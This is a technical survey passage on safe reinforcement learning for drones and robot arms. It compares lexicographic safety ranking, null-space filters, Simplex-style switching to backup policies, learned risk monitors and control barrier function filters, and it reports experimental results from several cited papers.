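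Few drone operators rank collision avoidance strictly above the mission, so a strict ranking is the wrong objective for most of them, even if training could achieve it perfectly.

Ranking safety above reward has a mathematical advantage over limiting average cost. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, there is a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the drone starts.

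The objection also applies only if completing the mission is riskier than staying put. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a map with an unsafe region and a longer, risk-free path around it. Under a strict ranking, the agent takes the longer path and still reaches the target, as it does under a constraint with a risk limit of zero.

### Thresholds and tolerances

The designer can get the drone to take off by treating small differences in safety as ties. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. One is an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, and the other is a relative tolerance, or slack, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows.

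*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula for a threshold, which clips each value at a fixed level m:

Q̂₁(s, a) = min(m, Q₁(s, a))

With m at 99.5%, the three safest actions in the example all score 99.5%, so the drone takes the one with the most points and goes around the row. But the controller also no longer ranks 99.9% above 99.5%, which makes the threshold very similar to an ordinary limit on risk. Tercan and Prabhu point out that when one policy can meet every threshold, the ranking is irrelevant and a constrained method can solve the same problem. If no policy can meet the threshold, the constrained problem has no solution, but the ranked one still selects the safest policy available.

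Thresholds also cause problems for Q-learning, which builds up the value of a whole flight one state at a time. A drone with a 30-minute deadline should behave differently after 5 minutes than after 25, but a state made up of its position and velocity doesn't include the elapsed time. Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded Q-learning performs very poorly in most cases and can fail to reach the goal. They propose training the policy directly and adjusting each update so that improving one objective does not worsen those ranked above it.

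A designer can set a relative tolerance without knowing what level of safety is achievable, but it doesn't cap the overall risk. If the safest action has a 10% chance of a crash, a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points permits 10.5%. The safety given up can also add up from one decision to the next. According to Tercan and Prabhu, an earlier method is proven to converge if the tolerances are small enough, but such tolerances are generally too tight to express what users want. Larger ones may still work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

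Even a designer who wants a strict ranking needs some tolerance, because the safety values are estimates. If a network scores one action at 99.8% and another at 99.9%, the difference may only be estimation error, and under a strict ranking that error would determine whether the drone flies.

### Null-space control

Ranking tasks is an older idea in robot control. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a common procedure that solves for the most important objective, adds a constraint to protect the result, and then moves on to the next objective. Null-space control applies the same principle to a robot's movements by limiting the lower-priority task to movements that don't disturb the higher-priority one.

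In *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022) give the standard filter for the lower task's command. If u₁ is the higher task's command and u₂ the lower task's, the robot executes

u = u₁ + (I − Jᵀ(Jᵀ)⁺) u₂

Here I is the identity matrix, and J is the Jacobian matrix, which relates changes in the command to changes in what the higher task controls. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one.

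Suppose a drone must keep its distance from a wall. Only movement toward or away from the wall affects the distance, so J = (0 1), and the null-space filter keeps the first component of a command and deletes the second. If the task policy commands 3 metres per second along the wall and 2 toward it, the filter turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). The filter removes the conflicting component at any level of risk, whereas some other controllers merge the task and safety actions, giving the safety policy more weight as risk rises.

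The filter can also make learning safer. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach a target near an obstacle, in ten trials of up to 300 attempts each. Without collision avoidance, the arm hit something in four trials. When they ranked avoidance above reaching and let the policy explore only the movements that avoidance left free, the arm never collided.

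However, the arm failed to learn the reaching task in any of these 20 trials. Lundell and colleagues then added another high-ranked task that held the gripper on a flat plane, which reduced the search from three dimensions to two. With this change, all ten trials succeeded, after an average of 84 attempts and again without collisions. They also used the approach to teach a real robot to grasp.

Unlike Skalse and colleagues' algorithms, this method applies the ranking from the first training attempt onward. It depends on a geometric description of the obstacles and on joints that follow their commands accurately.

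Null-space control also does not plan ahead, because it applies the filter separately at each moment. Rietz and colleagues describe a robot whose goal lies beyond a U-shaped obstacle. The robot drives straight into the U, and at the bottom the safety task blocks further progress. It avoids a collision but never reaches the goal, even though there is a clear route around the outside.

### The indifference space

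To escape such traps, the lower task has to learn what the higher task will permit later on. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method, PSQD, that does this for continuous actions. It replaces the null space with an "action indifference space", which contains every action that the safety value function rates as close enough to the best:

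A(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε }

This is the same test as Skalse and colleagues' filter, with ε as the tolerance. Nearly every velocity might pass in open air, but beside a wall only those that keep the drone away from it would.

PSQD writes the ranking as a sum of two terms:

Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

The indicator c is 1 for an action inside the indifference space and 0 for one outside it. Since ln 1 = 0, permitted actions keep their task value. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a forbidden action cannot be chosen, however high its task value.

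Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a ranked problem into one with a single scalar reward, which seems to contradict Shakerinava and colleagues' proof that no scalar reward can express strict priority. The proof concerns an exact ranking and finite rewards, whereas PSQD uses an infinite penalty and a tolerance that determines which actions incur it.

Because actions are continuous, the controller can't list them all. It draws candidates from the learned safety policy, rejects those outside the indifference space, and favours those with high task values among the rest. Training uses soft Q-learning, which rewards variety as well as performance, so the controller has many near-optimal safe actions to choose from when pursuing the task.

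Rietz and colleagues first trained obstacle avoidance and goal-reaching separately in a two-dimensional simulation. When they combined the two without further training, the agent never hit the ∩-shaped obstacle but sometimes got trapped inside it. They then retrained the task values within the indifference space, using only data from the earlier training. The agent learned to avoid the trap and performed about as well as a conventional path planner.

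Of the six methods compared, only PSQD kept collisions at zero while learning the second task. Some of the others earned more task reward by taking shortcuts through the obstacle.

The robot experiment used a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm with a nine-dimensional action. The higher-priority task was to stay out of a cube-shaped region, and the lower-priority task was to reach a target with the end of the arm. PSQD kept the arm out of the region even before retraining, and retraining improved its performance considerably. A baseline that added the two value functions moved the arm through the forbidden region. The paper reports these results as average returns and does not give a collision rate.

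The main weakness is the choice of ε. Rietz and colleagues set it by hand, in the units of a learned value function that may be hard to interpret. They suggest checking which actions it excludes in a few important states. If the safety values are wrong, the indifference space will contain unsafe actions, and the infinite penalty won't apply to them.

### LexiSafe: learning from recorded data

A drone can avoid crashing during training if it learns from recorded flights instead of its own attempts. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a ranking by training one policy in two phases, first to reduce safety cost and then to raise reward. In both phases, the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the data contain little information about actions that nobody tried.

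LexiSafe ranks safety above reward less strictly than its name suggests. Its reward phase allows any policy whose expected cost is within a threshold, κ, and enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier. LexiSafe is therefore a constrained method with a separate safety phase.

Its safety guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − p,

expected cost ≤ κ + O( c_max √C √(dL log d + log(1/p)) / ((1 − γ)² √N) )

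The O( ) notation leaves out a constant factor. Here c_max is the highest possible cost per step, the network has d parameters in L layers, and N is the number of recorded steps. The coverage constant C is large if the policy visits situations that are rare in the data, and the theorem requires it to be finite. Because N appears under a square root, halving the error term takes four times as much data.

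The bound is very loose. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000, and having a million recorded steps reduces that by a factor of only 1,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be conservative for deep networks and that the coverage constant is hard to check in practice.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to the policy at the end of the safety phase. The matching theorem for the reward phase bounds how much reward the final policy loses, but not how much its cost rises. The evidence that the final policy stays within the cost limit comes from experiments.

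Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks, with 250 test episodes per task. They divided each cost by its limit, so a policy counts as safe if its score is below 1. LexiSafe was safe on all 12 tasks. So were two earlier methods: FISOR, which uses hard constraints, and LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance. The table shows all three methods' results on DroneCircle, the only drone task, and their averages over the seven tasks in its group.

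| Method | Drone reward | Drone cost | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe had the highest average reward and the highest average cost of the three. If lower cost always took priority, FISOR would rank first. Yang and colleagues treat all costs below the limit as equally acceptable, which is reasonable if the limit is well chosen.

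They also tested a version with several ranked costs on a simulated car. When they ranked crashes above speeding, training reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then raised reward while keeping both costs within their limits. When they ranked speeding above crashes, training reduced speeding first. They also tried a weighted sum, raising the crash weight from 10 to 5,000, but none of the weights produced a satisfactory policy.

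### Steering a generative policy

All the learning methods so far build the ranking into training. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) applies a ranking to a trained policy without retraining it. The method works on generative policies, which refine random noise step by step into a planned movement.

They tested it on a simulated delivery robot on wheels. The higher-ranked cost, g, measures the risk that the robot can't cross the ground ahead, for example because of a high kerb. The lower-ranked cost, f, measures driving on lawns. The policy proposes 16 paths, and the method adjusts each one by moving it a small step in the direction −d, where

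d = ∇f + λ∇g

λ = max( (φ − ∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0 )

The gradients ∇f and ∇g point in the directions that raise each cost fastest, and φ sets how quickly g must fall. Suppose ∇f = (−2, 1), ∇g = (1, 0) and φ = 0.5. Reducing the lawn cost alone would raise g at a rate of 2. The formula gives λ = 2.5 and d = (0.5, 1), so g falls at a rate of 0.5 while the path still moves by the full amount along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect g. This resembles the null-space filter, but it also moves the path toward safer ground.

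The method then chooses among the 16 adjusted paths. It keeps those within a tolerance of the lowest g, then those within a tolerance of the lowest f, and then those that make the most progress toward the goal. The policy's value estimate breaks remaining ties.

Jia and How ran 60 delivery trips three times with each method. They compared ranked steering with the unmodified policy, with ranked selection among unadjusted paths, and with the three best weighted sums from a search over 12 settings.

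| Method | Trips completed, of 60 | Trips stalled at a high step | Metres on lawn per trip | Metres driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 44.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 27.2 |
| Ranked selection only | 48.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 6.3–6.8 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Ranked steering and selection | 56.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 36.9 |

Ranked steering did better on both costs and completed more trips. The robot also drove over 9 metres farther per trip, though this may be partly because the other methods' trips ended early when the robot stalled.

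In simulated tasks with a robot arm, a well-tuned weighted sum performed about as well as a ranking. Jia and How attribute this to the costs varying less from one short arm movement to the next, so one fixed set of weights can preserve the ranking. On a long delivery route, however, the lawn cost can grow large enough to outweigh the higher-ranked cost.

The ranking was still easier to tune. In a task where the arm moved a rod between obstacles, ranked steering succeeded every time at all tested values of its main setting, from 0.1 to 1,000. The weighted sum, tested over the same range, did so only at a weight of 1.

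The protection for the higher-ranked cost holds only to first order, so it is accurate for very small steps, but a larger step can still raise the cost. Steering also considers only the path immediately ahead. Three of the 12 failures in 180 trips happened because the robot entered a dead end that looked good locally, where a kerb it couldn't climb blocked its way to the pavement. Jia and How conclude that avoiding such traps requires guidance over a longer horizon.

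## Switching to a safety policy when danger is near

Ranking methods compare safety and reward each time the controller picks an action. A simpler approach gives the task policy full control until a monitor detects danger, then gives full control to a safety policy. The task policy can be any network, because the decision to switch does not depend on its reward.

### The Simplex rule

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The safety controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll and pull.

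Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the switching rule as a formula. In this report's terms, the command u is

u = π_task(x) if x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_s + T_d

u = π_safe(x) otherwise

Here x is the current state and t is the time. The monitor predicts x′, the state one control period later if the robot follows the task policy's command. S is the set of states from which the safety policy can bring the robot back without breaking the safety constraint, so the edge of S is the threshold for switching. After a switch at time t_s, the safety policy keeps control for at least the dwell time, T_d.

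*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) requires S to be a safe set that is control-invariant under the safety policy, meaning that the policy can keep the robot in S once it is there. The monitor allows a task command only if the robot is predicted to end in S, so safety takes strict priority over the task. The robot never leaves S, provided that it starts there, the prediction is accurate, and the safety policy performs as well on the robot as in the analysis.

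### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the delivery drone flies down a corridor at 5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 metres to brake, plus 0.5 metres for a delay of 0.1 seconds, so it stops in 3 metres. There is an obstacle every 5 metres, and the monitor measures the distance to the next one. When that distance falls to the threshold, the safety policy slows the drone to 1 metre per second and steers it around the obstacle.

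| | Threshold of 3 metres | Threshold of 6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Room to spare after an emergency stop from full speed | None | 3 metres |
| Task policy's share of the corridor | 2 of every 5 metres | None |
| Time to fly 100 metres | A little over 40 seconds | 100 seconds |

At a constant 5 metres per second, the flight would take 20 seconds. With the 3-metre threshold, the task policy speeds up for 2 metres after each obstacle before the safety policy slows the drone again. With the 6-metre threshold, the next obstacle is always within range, so the task policy never gets control, and the drone would never complete its mission if the safety policy could only brake and hover.

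The 3-metre threshold is faster but leaves no room for error. If the delay were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, a drone braking from full speed would still be moving at 2.2 metres per second when it reached the obstacle.

A threshold that depends on speed reduces this conflict. At 2 metres per second, the drone needs only 0.6 metres to stop, so the task policy could keep control for 4.4 of every 5 metres.

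A better safety policy also helps because it can rescue the drone from more states. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, replacing a hand-designed safety policy with a learned one raised the share of recoverable states from 60% to 84% for a simulated quadrotor flying loops. The quadrotor then followed its planned loop more closely than with any other method that was safe in every run. When fewer states were recoverable, the task policy had to cut the loop short.

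### Three controllers and two distances

In *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) switched wheeled robots between three controllers based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. In open space, or when the goal was closer than any obstacle, a conventional controller drove the robot straight toward its goal. A learned policy took over at medium distances, and a safety policy at very short ones.

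The paper lists the outer threshold as 0.1 and the inner one as 0.8. These values must have been swapped, because otherwise the learned policy would never be in control. If the inner threshold is 0.1 metres, a robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second covers that distance in the time between two decisions.

The safety policy used the same network as the learned policy. The software divided the laser readings by 1.25, so that obstacles appeared closer, and limited the robot to half its top speed. If the robot was already moving faster than that, the software sent a stop command. This made the robot more cautious, but the network could still make the same mistakes in an emergency that it makes at normal speed.

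In a test where 20 robots crossed a circle, the learned policy alone brought 98.27% of them to their goals without a collision. With switching, all of them arrived, slightly faster on average. In a more crowded test, with one robot per square metre, switching reduced collisions but left slightly more robots stuck. Fan and colleagues attribute the increase in stuck robots to the safety policy stopping robots that would otherwise have crashed.

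They would have preferred to learn the thresholds from data, but found it difficult to guarantee that a learned rule would recognise emergencies reliably.

### Agile But Safe: a learned reach-avoid value

Switching at a fixed distance doesn't account for speed, direction or what the task policy is about to do. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed distance with a learned value that depends on all three. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had an "agile" policy for running to a goal among obstacles and a recovery policy for emergencies.

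The reach-avoid value combines two functions of the state. The failure function ζ is positive if the robot is colliding, and the target function l is zero or negative if it is at the goal. The value of a state s under the agile policy is

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

where s′ is the next state if the agile policy stays in control. V is zero or negative when the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision on the way.

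Suppose a run lasts three steps, with l equal to 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and ζ equal to −1 throughout. V is −0.1 at the last step, and applying the formula backward gives −0.1 for the other two steps as well, so the run is safe from the start. If the robot instead collides at the second step, ζ is 1 at that step, so V is 1 there and 0.5 at the first step. The positive value at the first step gives one step of warning before the collision. V is also positive if the robot never collides but fails to reach its goal in time.

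To learn this value, He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. They trained a network to estimate V from the robot's velocity, the position of its goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. They calculated the training target at each step from the formula, using the network's earlier estimate for the next state and a discount factor of 0.999999 to help the estimates converge.

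A sudden jump in ζ at the moment of collision made the value hard to learn, so ζ was raised gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. Without this change, the complete system collided in 14.7% of test runs instead of 5.7%.

The recovery policy takes over when V reaches −0.05. The software then searches for the velocity that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping V below −0.05, and the recovery policy tracks that velocity.

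Each controller was tested in 10,000 simulated runs with tightly packed obstacles, and the test was repeated with three separately trained versions of each. The comparison included a policy trained with a Lagrangian multiplier.

| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Reached goal | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 21.7% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile and recovery policies | 5.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 2.08 m/s |
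| Lagrangian policy | 9.1% | 13.5% | 77.4% | 1.41 m/s |

Switching prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the success rate hardly changed because timeouts rose by almost as much as collisions fell. This is still a good trade for a robot that can break itself or hurt someone. The robot that switched policies was also much faster and collided less often than the Lagrangian one.

The real robot reached a peak speed of 3.1 metres per second. With switching, it succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three test sites.

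Agile But Safe lacks the Simplex guarantee because its monitor predicts whether the agile policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy can still prevent a collision. By the time V reaches the threshold, it may be too late to prevent one. Tairan He and colleagues also trained V only with stationary obstacles, and they warn that an obstacle moving faster than the recovery policy's top speed may hit the robot.

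### Replacing a robot arm's risky actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) first trained a backup policy to move a robot arm out of the way of obstacles. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor simulated the arm carrying out the task policy's next action and the backup policy taking over afterward. If this led to a collision in the simulation, the arm carried out the backup policy's action instead.

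The arm never collides if the simulation is accurate and finds a safe backup movement often enough. However, simulating half a second of movement took more than half a second on the computer used. A single simulation is also unreliable when obstacles move at random.

They therefore trained a risk network on earlier simulations of the backup policy to estimate the probability of a collision. The controller replaces the task policy's action whenever this estimate exceeds a threshold. With this network, the whole controller needed less than a fifth of the available computing time.

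The table shows results for two simulated environments. In one, balls fly at the arm from random directions, and in the other, a person reaches for random points nearby. Kiemel and colleagues set each threshold so that the backup policy replaced a chosen share of actions at the start of training.

| Environment | Actions replaced at start of training | Targets reached per second | Average time until a collision |
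|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 15% | 0.70 | 69 seconds |
| Balls | 30% | 0.52 | 89 seconds |
| Person | 6.5% | 0.79 | 96 seconds |
| Person | 7.5% | 0.49 | 191 seconds |

A stricter threshold made the arm safer but slower in both environments. The gain in safety was small in the environment with the balls. Even with no task to perform, the backup policy collided there after 85 seconds on average, because no position was out of reach of every new ball.

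Stopping is a poor safety policy when the obstacles move. With random task actions in the ball environment, an arm whose only safety policy was braking collided after an average of 21 seconds. With the learned backup policy and a two-second simulation, it lasted 160 seconds.

### Chattering at the threshold

If the task policy regains control as soon as the danger passes, control can switch between the two policies many times a second, which is called chattering. The delivery drone might brake 3 metres from an obstacle, drift back to 3.1 metres, speed up and brake again. Jäger and colleagues point out that rapid switching can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

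*Dual Agent Learning Based Aerial Trajectory Tracking* (Garg, Masnavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone with two learned policies. One follows a planned path and the other avoids obstacles. The controller switches between them and never combines their commands. Its monitor checks whether the drone's velocity points toward an obstacle detected by its laser scanner.

They found that a simple switch could leave the drone stuck near an obstacle, so under their formula the tracking policy regains control only if it can fly for a set number of steps without triggering the monitor again. However, they describe the actual check as testing only whether a recent state triggered the monitor, which is closer to a fixed waiting time.

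In simulation, the switched policies completed all six test courses, while a single policy trained for both tasks collided in five of them. Garg and colleagues do not report collision rates over repeated flights, and the only moving obstacle approached at 0.1 metres per second. Their avoidance policy also earns reward for approaching the goal, so safety does not have strict priority even when that policy has full control.

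The surest way to prevent chattering is never to return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe this as the traditional approach and present a way to return control. A compromise is to set a dwell time, a minimum wait between switches. Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, use one to stop a learned policy from switching too quickly between approved settings for a quadrotor's controller.

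A long dwell time can cancel the benefit of the task policy. Jäger and colleagues tested their 2025 controller on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations of the safety controller from thousands of starting states.

On a track with sharp corners, switching reduced the robot's largest deviation from 1.375 to 0.708 metres. Its average speed fell from 0.730 to 0.492 metres per second, almost exactly the speed of the safety controller alone. On a gently curving track, where the learned controller was already safe, switching barely changed the robot's speed.

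Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaced the fixed wait with a test of whether the robot has recovered:

xᵀPx ≤ αc

Here x contains the robot's sideways and heading errors, and the matrix P combines them into one measure of distance from the path. The number c marks the edge of a region in which the safety controller provably brings the robot back to the path. With α below 1, the robot must be well inside this region before the task policy regains control. This gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning is called hysteresis.

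They tried the new rule on a real robot driven by a network that imitates a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the longest intervention they counted lasted about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

Another option is to merge the two policies' commands, as UEREBot does for a walking robot and AutoSafe does during learning. Tests of both systems measured the downsides of hard switching.

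### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor's false alarms slow the mission down, but a danger it misses can cause a crash, so designers usually have reason to prefer an early switch.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that a mathematically sound monitor can fail badly when its model is incomplete. They reversed the task controller's steering and tested how far ahead the monitor needed to look. In all 4,000 simulated runs that matched the model exactly, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within a metre of its path.

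With the same one-step prediction, the real robot broke the limit in every setup, and the largest deviation was 11.44 metres. Predicting ten steps ahead prevented most violations, but it took 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, to prevent all of them. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The longer prediction made up for this in the tests, but Jäger and colleagues chose its length by experiment and did not prove that it was long enough.

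The monitor also has to estimate how sharply the path bends. Using many points along the path smooths out noise but can hide a sharp bend, while using only a few can trigger false alarms.

Learned monitors add their own errors. Agile But Safe allows for them by setting its threshold at −0.05, slightly stricter than zero. Collision rates stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1. The remaining collisions probably come from situations that the network badly misjudges or that the recovery policy can't escape, and small changes to the threshold don't fix either problem.

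The monitor also depends on the robot's vision. Agile But Safe's only collision in a dim corridor happened because the network that estimates obstacle distances failed to detect an object.

Kiemel and colleagues' results suggest how much safety a robot arm can lose when its monitor uses a learned network instead of simulation. In an environment where obstacles followed predictable orbits, an arm taking random actions went more than 2,000 seconds without a collision when the monitor simulated two seconds ahead. With risk networks, arms trained to reach targets collided after an average of 423 to 1,647 seconds, depending on the network and threshold. The comparison is inexact because the arms were performing different tasks.

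## Correcting unsafe commands in fast drone flight

A safety filter can replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, a method called action projection. Switching to a safety policy instead discards the task policy's command, even when a small change would have made it safe. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used action projection on a drone that flew through a forest at up to 7.5 metres per second.

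### Control barrier functions

The filter needs a rule that separates safe commands from unsafe ones. A common choice is a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A command passes if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when h is large but not at all when h reaches zero, so a drone that starts safe and always meets the condition stays safe.

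Suppose a drone follows velocity commands instantly. It is 2 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so the margin h is 1.5 metres. If the drone approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 1, the condition becomes −v ≥ −1.5, so the drone may approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second.

If the policy commands 3 metres per second, the filter finds the smallest correction by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

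minimise (u − 3)² subject to u ≤ 1.5

The answer is u = 1.5. At 1.25 metres from the wall, the speed limit has fallen to 0.75 metres per second. The drone keeps slowing as it nears the half-metre line, so it never crosses it.

The constant α sets how late the filter acts. With α = 4, the drone could approach at 3 metres per second until it was 1.25 metres from the wall, and would then have to brake much harder.

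The filter changes only the part of the command that matters for safety. If the policy commands 3 metres per second toward the wall and 2 along it, the filter reduces the first to 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. A null-space filter would remove all movement toward the wall. The optimization program doesn't include task reward, so safety has strict priority whenever the program has a solution and the drone can carry it out.

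### Why limited braking makes h harder to find

Under the formal definition in *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a measure of distance is a valid control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition and that the robot can execute. Distance to the wall qualifies for an ideal velocity-controlled drone because such a drone can always stop.

A real drone has momentum, so no command can change its velocity instantly. If it is 2 metres from the wall and flying toward it at 7 metres per second, then h = 1.5 and dh/dt = −7, and no command meets the condition.

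One remedy is to include the stopping distance in h:

h = D − 0.5 − v²/2a

D is the distance to the wall and a is the maximum braking deceleration. Full braking keeps h constant, so the condition holds. This works for a straight approach to a flat wall. In a forest, the available braking depends on the drone's tilt, its thrust and the wind, and swerving around one tree can bring the drone too close to another.

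Another remedy is a high-order control barrier function, which brings acceleration into the condition:

d²h/dt² + α₁ dh/dt + α₀h ≥ 0

The drone's command can now affect the result, but the drone may still be unable to brake as hard as the condition requires. Suppose h is again the distance to an obstacle minus the margin, and the obstacle comes into view when h is 7 metres and the drone is flying toward it at 7 metres per second. With α₁ = 2 and α₀ = 1, the condition requires braking at 7 metres per second squared. A drone that can brake at only 5 can't meet the condition, even though it could stop within 4.9 metres. If the obstacle had been in view earlier, the filter would have started slowing the drone gently at h = 14 metres. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the drone can see as well as how hard it can brake.

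### The policy and its training reward

The policy developed by Jiarui Zhang and colleagues receives a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, the drone's velocity and attitude, the previous command and the target's position. It outputs a thrust and a desired roll, pitch and yaw 100 times a second, and the PX4 autopilot tracks them. The network keeps a memory of earlier observations, which helps when an obstacle leaves the camera's view.

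The policy was trained with PPO on 1,000 simulated quadrotors at once, in 16 scenes of trees and cylinders. The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms for progress, safety, smoothness, collisions, success, speed and height. Two terms use a complete map of the scene, which the drone doesn't have in flight.

The progress term rewards the drone for getting closer to the target along the shortest route around the obstacles, calculated with Dijkstra's algorithm. A reward based on straight-line distance would encourage the drone to fly into dead ends.

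The safety term turns the barrier condition into a penalty:

r_safety = clip(dh/dt + γh, −2, 0)

Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin, and γ plays the role of α. The term is zero when the drone meets the condition and falls to −2 at worst. With γ = 1, a drone that has h = 0.5 metres and is closing at 2 metres per second scores −1.5. Unlike a fixed margin, this penalty depends on speed. At 5 metres per second, the barrier penalty gave a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 87.1% when the margin was doubled to 0.4 metres instead. Zhang and colleagues explain that wider margins close off narrow gaps.

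The penalty is still one term in a weighted sum, so any strict priority for safety has to come from the filter.

### The filter in flight

The filter converts the policy's command into an acceleration, a_raw, and finds the nearest obstacle point in the depth camera's data. Let r be the vector from that point to the drone. (The paper describes r as pointing the other way, but its formulas require this direction.) The barrier function is B = ‖r‖² − r_safe², where r_safe is the safety radius, and the filter solves

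minimise ½‖a − a_raw‖²

subject to 2r·a ≥ −2‖v‖² − 2α₁r·v − α₀B

The constraint is the high-order condition with the derivatives of B written out. If a_raw satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough acceleration directly away from the obstacle point to satisfy it. The calculation takes 0.09 milliseconds on average and always less than 0.39, while commands are 10 milliseconds apart.

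With a single constraint and no limit on the acceleration a, the program has a solution unless the drone is exactly at the obstacle point. But the motors may not be able to produce that acceleration. The filter also considers only the nearest point, so it can push the drone toward another obstacle. Handling several constraints at once is harder. Zhang and colleagues chose α₁ and α₀ by trial and error.

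### Results with and without the filter

The main test of each component used eight cluttered scenes that were not part of the policy's training, with 50 flights per scene at each target speed. The table shows the percentage of successful flights.

| Controller | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line progress reward | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Shortest-route progress reward | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
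| The same, plus the barrier penalty | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| The same, plus the filter in flight | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

The filter raised success at every speed, and the largest gain was almost 23 points at 7 metres per second. At that speed and above, the barrier penalty alone made the policy slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a drone flies fast, small changes in its commands affect safety so much that the policy can't learn the limits from reward alone. In complex simulated scenes, the filter intervened in 13% of control steps.

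They report success rates but not collision rates. A flight also counts as a failure if the drone never gets within 5 metres of its goal, so the full system collided in at most 25% of flights at 7 metres per second and 52.5% at 9. They think most failures at 3 metres per second came from the drone getting stuck. A slow drone spends longer near dead ends, and the filter's corrections can cancel much of its forward movement.

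A second test compared the full system with four existing systems in 16 unseen scenes, with 160 flights per system at each speed. One of the four, Ego-Planner, is a conventional planner, and the other three use learning.

| Target speed | Zhang and colleagues | DiffPhys | YOPO | NavRL | Ego-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 96.9% | 70.6% | 26.9% | 43.1% | 70.6% |
| 5 m/s | 96.3% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
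| 7 m/s | 73.8% | 57.5% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 9 m/s | 56.9% | 51.3% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

At the highest target speed, DiffPhys flew at only about 3 metres per second, while Zhang and colleagues' drone averaged 7.58 in its successful flights, so their results are further apart than they appear. The comparison is between whole systems that were trained differently, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the filter.

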